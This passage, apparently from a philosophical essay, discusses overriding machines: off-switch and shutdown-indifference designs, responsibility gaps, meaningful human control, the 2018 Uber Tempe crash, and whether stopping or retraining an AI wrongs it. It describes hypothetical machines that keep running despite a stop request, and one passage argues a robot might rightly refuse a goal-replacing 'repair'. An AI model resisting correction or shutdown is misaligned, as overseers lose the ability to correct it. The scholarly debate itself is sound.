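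Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a loss. Suppose a machine can collect one coin in the short game and nine in the long one. An ordinary learner always extends the game and gets nine. A neutral one chooses each length half the time and gets (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 9) = 5 on average. Both score as perfectly useful because each collects every coin it could in the time it has. The loss has no upper limit, since the longer game could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues recognised that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

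Thornley's supporters could answer that this loss arises only where a machine can affect how long it runs, which is where its designers want it to be neutral. But many ordinary tasks involve choices that affect how long a machine runs. A delivery robot that was neutral about this might have no reason to recharge its battery.

Thorstad also doubts that the solution is necessary. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it, but drops it when asked, because the request changes its preference. The first theorem describes a machine that nobody has asked to stop. Once someone asks, a machine that cares about people's wishes may rank the outcomes differently, and the request is also evidence that continuing could end badly. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why a machine would ignore such evidence. Carey's example is part of an explanation, because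 a machine with a sign error could understand the request and still calculate that it should continue. It is still unclear how likely such an error is in a real machine.

### Has the machine been overridden, or has it decided?

If a machine stops because its own decision process gives weight to the signal, one can argue that it decided to stop. In the off-switch game, the machine compares 6 with 2 and waits. It would have acted at once if it had believed that the person was wrong half the time, so its own beliefs determine whether it waits. Its waiting also fits McCarthy's minimal case of free will, "I can, but I won't", because the machine is able to disable the switch but doesn't, since it ranks waiting higher.

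One can also argue that the person overrode the machine. It rated the action at 2 and switching off at 0, so it would have acted if left alone. When she pressed the switch, she blocked that choice, and once the machine had started to wait, its own rating no longer affected what happened. The two descriptions are compatible if they apply to different moments, because the machine decided to let her choose before she decided against the action.

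The answer is less clear for a machine with utility indifference. Before someone presses the button, the machine pursues its normal work, and afterwards it pursues a proper shutdown. It selects the shutdown by its own calculation, but the person has just changed the goal of that calculation. In Pereboom's Case 1, pressing a button similarly alters Plum's reasoning but leaves him to reach the decision himself. Someone who thinks Plum doesn't really decide should say the same about this machine.

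A machine that weighs a stop signal against other evidence might obey an engineer and ignore a toddler. This selectiveness is a good reason to say that the machine decides, but it also means that an operator can't be sure it will stop. Designers could give the signal so much weight that nothing outweighs it, as with Blum and Blum's processor whose messages always win. The machine would then stop on every request and have little left to decide. Unlike a power cut, the stop would still pass through the machine's decision process, where a fault could prevent it.

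In Thornley's design, pressing a button sends a signal that shuts the machine down immediately, so the stop is an override. Before any press, the machine's incomplete preferences give it no reason to interfere with the button. If the design worked, a press would override the machine's current action without going against any preference it had about being shut down.

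## Who is responsible after an override, and can the machine be wronged?

A police officer who drives a robotaxi out of an ambulance's way is responsible for where it goes, just as he would be in his own car. It is harder to say who is responsible when someone had a working override and didn't use it, or used it because of a misleading instrument. And if a machine had interests, stopping it might be unfair to the machine.

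### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer's manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

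Matthias thinks this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn, and he compares two imaginary Mars rovers. A technician on Earth steers the first through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be responsible, so society bears the cost, as with other accidents that are nobody's fault. The second rover steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with estimates of how hard each crossing was, and uses them to judge new terrain. If this rover falls into a hole, the operator can say he gave no command that sent it there, and the programmer can say the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover acted on experience it acquired on Mars.

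Matthias describes a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control over a machine's action to be held responsible for it. He argues that better programming can't close the gap, because a machine that learns by trial and error while it works has to make errors.

The argument is more convincing for a single action than for the decision to use the machine. A company that knows its machine will make mistakes still chooses where to run it and what harm those mistakes could do. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

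Matthias points out that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that works too fast, such as the controller for sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building. A stop button on such a machine would put a person nominally in charge, but she would have no basis for deciding when to press it. The override would therefore not close the responsibility gap, even though it seems to give someone control again.

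### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, beyond having an override button. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They build on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, but treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act.

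- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

The tracking condition adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A weapon's sensors track the presence of children if they would report children whenever children were there, and not otherwise. Sensors can fail this condition even if all their reports so far have been correct. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

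Tracing requires the same person to understand both what the machine can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, although everyone may have acted in good faith.

By these conditions, a person far from the machine may have meaningful control, and a person beside it may lack it, for instance if her job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, a planner could even keep it under control by running it only on roads without cyclists.

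Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. He understands the weapon and it does what he wants, so he has meaningful control over it and is culpable.

### The nearest human

Investigators and the press may blame a person who had very little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology instead, while the nearest human operator takes the blame.

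One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which a human override made worse. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

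Two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Twenty years later, a journalist said in a documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. That may be true, but it leaves out why they intervened. They had the authority to override the system, and they acted on wrong information from a control room that other people had designed. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that clogged and started the accident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation.

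### The crash in Tempe

Elish opens her paper with a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across the road outside a pedestrian crossing. The automated system was driving, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The car detected Herzberg early enough to avoid her. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software kept changing its classification of her and had no provision for people who cross the road outside a pedestrian crossing. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, adds that the software restarted its tracking with each change, so it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

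| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her |
| 1.5 | Planned to swerve around her, treating her as a stationary object |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator that the car was slowing down |

Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off whenever the computer was driving. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that the company relied on the operator to intervene, but that she was looking down towards her phone. She was watching a video, according to Fortune (2019).

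The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing and Herzberg's own crossing. Earlier in 2019, prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

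Matthias's responsibility gap explains little of this. The published findings don't suggest that the car had learned a fault nobody could have foreseen. Pedestrians often cross the road outside crosswalks, and Uber told investigators that its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers therefore had the kind of control that the programmers of Matthias's rover lack.

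The car clearly failed the tracking condition, because its software's prediction of the pedestrian's path depended on where she crossed, which doesn't affect people's reasons for not hitting her. Whether the tracing condition was met is less clear. The developers knew that the emergency functions were off, while the company expected the operator to deal with any emergency. Fortune reports that the unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan, so it may have had nobody whose job required both kinds of understanding.

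Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The courts punished the nearest human and nobody at the company, as one would expect from Elish's account. But a crumple zone is someone with limited control, and Vasquez had a working brake pedal and steering wheel that she neglected. She and Uber could each be fully at fault for their own part.

Uber itself might also be responsible, not just the individuals who worked there. List argues that companies can meet his conditions for free will, and he cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who holds that companies act freely and are morally responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would still require an individual human, because they want someone who can take steps to prevent harm.

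### When not intervening is a fault

A person who could have overridden a machine is responsible for failing to do so only if she had enough time, enough information and the authority to act. The alert in Tempe gave Vasquez none of the time she needed. At 40 miles per hour the car covered about 17.9 metres a second. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs

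(17.9 × 1.5) + 17.9² / (2 × 5) ≈ 58.9 metres

to stop, a distance it covers in 3.3 seconds. When the alert sounded, it was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

By then Vasquez was in much the same position as Fischer's John, who could not have saved the drowning child however hard he tried, but she was not in that position three or four seconds earlier. The NTSB notes that the road was dry and had street lighting, so an attentive driver might have seen Herzberg in time to stop, or at least to hit her at a lower speed. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, such as Vasquez's choice to look away, just as a drunk driver who can no longer steer properly is responsible because he chose to drink.

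Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. People are bad at watching for rare events, as Mackworth's clock experiment showed, so a company that relies on their constant attention has to expect lapses, though this doesn't excuse an operator for watching a video.

A person can have plenty of time to act and still lack information or authority. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who can override a collision-avoidance system but normally defer to it. Before flying, a pilot should check, or have someone else check, that the aircraft will let him do what he may have to do. If he skips the check, he can be responsible for being helpless later. If the designers made the check impossible or unduly difficult, responsibility shifts back to them. A remote agent whose advice a car may reject has even less authority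 than a pilot. She is responsible for giving an accurate answer, but not for everything the car does with it.

Hooker would drop the search for a responsible party. He thinks that, since physical and social factors determine what every agent does, "holding people responsible" is a way to encourage better behaviour. Lawmakers should therefore ask which rule gives the best results, and might make manufacturers pay for harm even when they took every precaution. This would have dealt with compensation in Tempe, but not with whether Vasquez deserved a conviction, which many people want a theory of responsibility to settle.

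### Could the machine take the blame?

On List's account, a machine with free will wouldn't necessarily be morally responsible, because responsibility also requires the capacity to think about right and wrong. Great apes, for example, plausibly have free will as he defines it but largely lack that capacity. A company therefore can't transfer its blame to a car just by showing that the car made a real choice.

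Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, set a higher standard for free choice than List does. They argue that it requires self-consciousness and self-control, including the ability to recognise an action as one's own. In their simulation, a virus takes over a robot's movements whenever the robot intends to help an injured comrade, and makes it attack him instead. The robot infers intentions from the actions it observes, so it concludes that it intended both to help and to harm. A second version, which has rules for recognising which actions its own intentions caused and a means of stopping itself, foils the attack.

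The simulation also suggests that a legitimate override and a hijacking can look the same from inside the machine. A robot that blocks every movement it didn't intend would therefore also block its operators, so it would need some way to check who sent the command.

### Does an override wrong the machine?

A person wrongs a machine only if they violate a duty owed to the machine itself, not just to its owner. List's definition of free will doesn't establish such a duty. He treats free will and consciousness as separate, so a system could choose and control its actions without experiencing anything. If only beings with experiences can be harmed, as many philosophers think, overriding such a system would take away its control without harming it.

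Hooker disagrees, because he derives a duty to machines from agency alone. He argues that someone who interferes with another agent for certain reasons must, to be consistent, accept the same interference with herself, which contradicts her own plans. An owner who reasonably treats her household robot as an agent may not lock it in a closet while she's on holiday, so long as it behaves properly, and she may not throw it away when a better model comes out. Hooker doubts she has any duty to make it happy.

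His principle still permits many overrides. A plan has conditions, such as "cross the street if no car is coming", so pulling someone away from a car they haven't noticed doesn't violate their autonomy. Stopping unethical behaviour doesn't violate autonomy either, provided the interference stops only that behaviour. If the robot wrecks the furniture between cleaning tasks, the owner may install a fix that stops only the wrecking. She may also power the robot down for repair, because a fully autonomous robot would consent.

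That last step dismisses a refusal too easily. Hooker thinks the robot may have a duty to undergo repair, so a refusal would count as a defect in its reasoning rather than an objection. But a robot might have good reasons for refusing, perhaps because the "repair" would replace its goals, and it would then need someone willing to listen to its reasons.

Another argument for a duty starts from interests rather than agency. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant respect, and that being made of different material or having been designed isn't relevant in itself. A future machine with the same psychological and social features as a person would therefore deserve similar consideration, which would presumably cover its interest in directing its own life. In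 *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they added that designers should give such a machine a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore values other than the designers' own.

Thornley's machine, which is designed to accept a stop signal, has no preference about being shut down, so shutting it down wouldn't frustrate it. Schwitzgebel and Garza could reply that designing a person-like machine to be indifferent to its own end may itself wrong it. They describe a conscious solar probe whose makers gave it a cheerful desire to destroy itself by diving into the Sun, and they don't think its enthusiasm makes this acceptable.

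Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) conclude in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* that there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI systems and protecting the systems themselves. Developers constrain, watch, alter and shut down AI systems, and doing these things to people or animals would raise serious ethical questions. Long and colleagues recommend looking for measures that serve both aims and preparing to deal with the conflicts that remain.

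One reply is that present machines have no such interests. A rover has a waypoint, but there is little reason to think that missing it is bad for the rover. The same seems true of a robotaxi that an operator stops. The argument from interests therefore gives no reason to hesitate before stopping either machine. It is harder to be confident about systems with richer goals and models of themselves, because philosophers don't agree on what consciousness requires.

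Even if a machine did have interests, people's interests could outweigh them. A bystander may restrain an attacker without denying the attacker's moral standing. But the danger justifies only as much interference as is needed to prevent harm. Letting an ambulance pass would easily justify a ten-minute pause. Permanently deleting the machine, or rewriting its values for the owner's convenience, would need much stronger reasons. Stop signals are therefore among the easier overrides to defend, as long as someone can restart the machine with its memory and goals intact.

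### What the public believes

Opinion surveys can show what people are likely to assume about machines' free will when they assign blame, though not whether machines have it. List cites a survey by Astobiza, *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* (2024), and says the beliefs it found suggest a "broadly negative answer".

Research by Andrew Monroe and others, which Bello and colleagues cite, suggests that people call a choice freer when it fits the agent's desires, seems intentional and is unconstrained. The same factors predict whether they blame the agent. People don't seem to require a soul or an exemption from physical causes to call a choice free. By that standard, an override would make a machine's behaviour look less free because it adds a constraint.

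People may connect free will with consciousness more closely than List does. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (2020), Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described humanoid robots to people and found that attributions of free will went along with attributions of conscious feelings. For *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues collected 3,500 responses from American adults in 2021 and 2023 about sentience, the capacity for such feelings. In 2023, one in five believed that some existing AI system was sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI.
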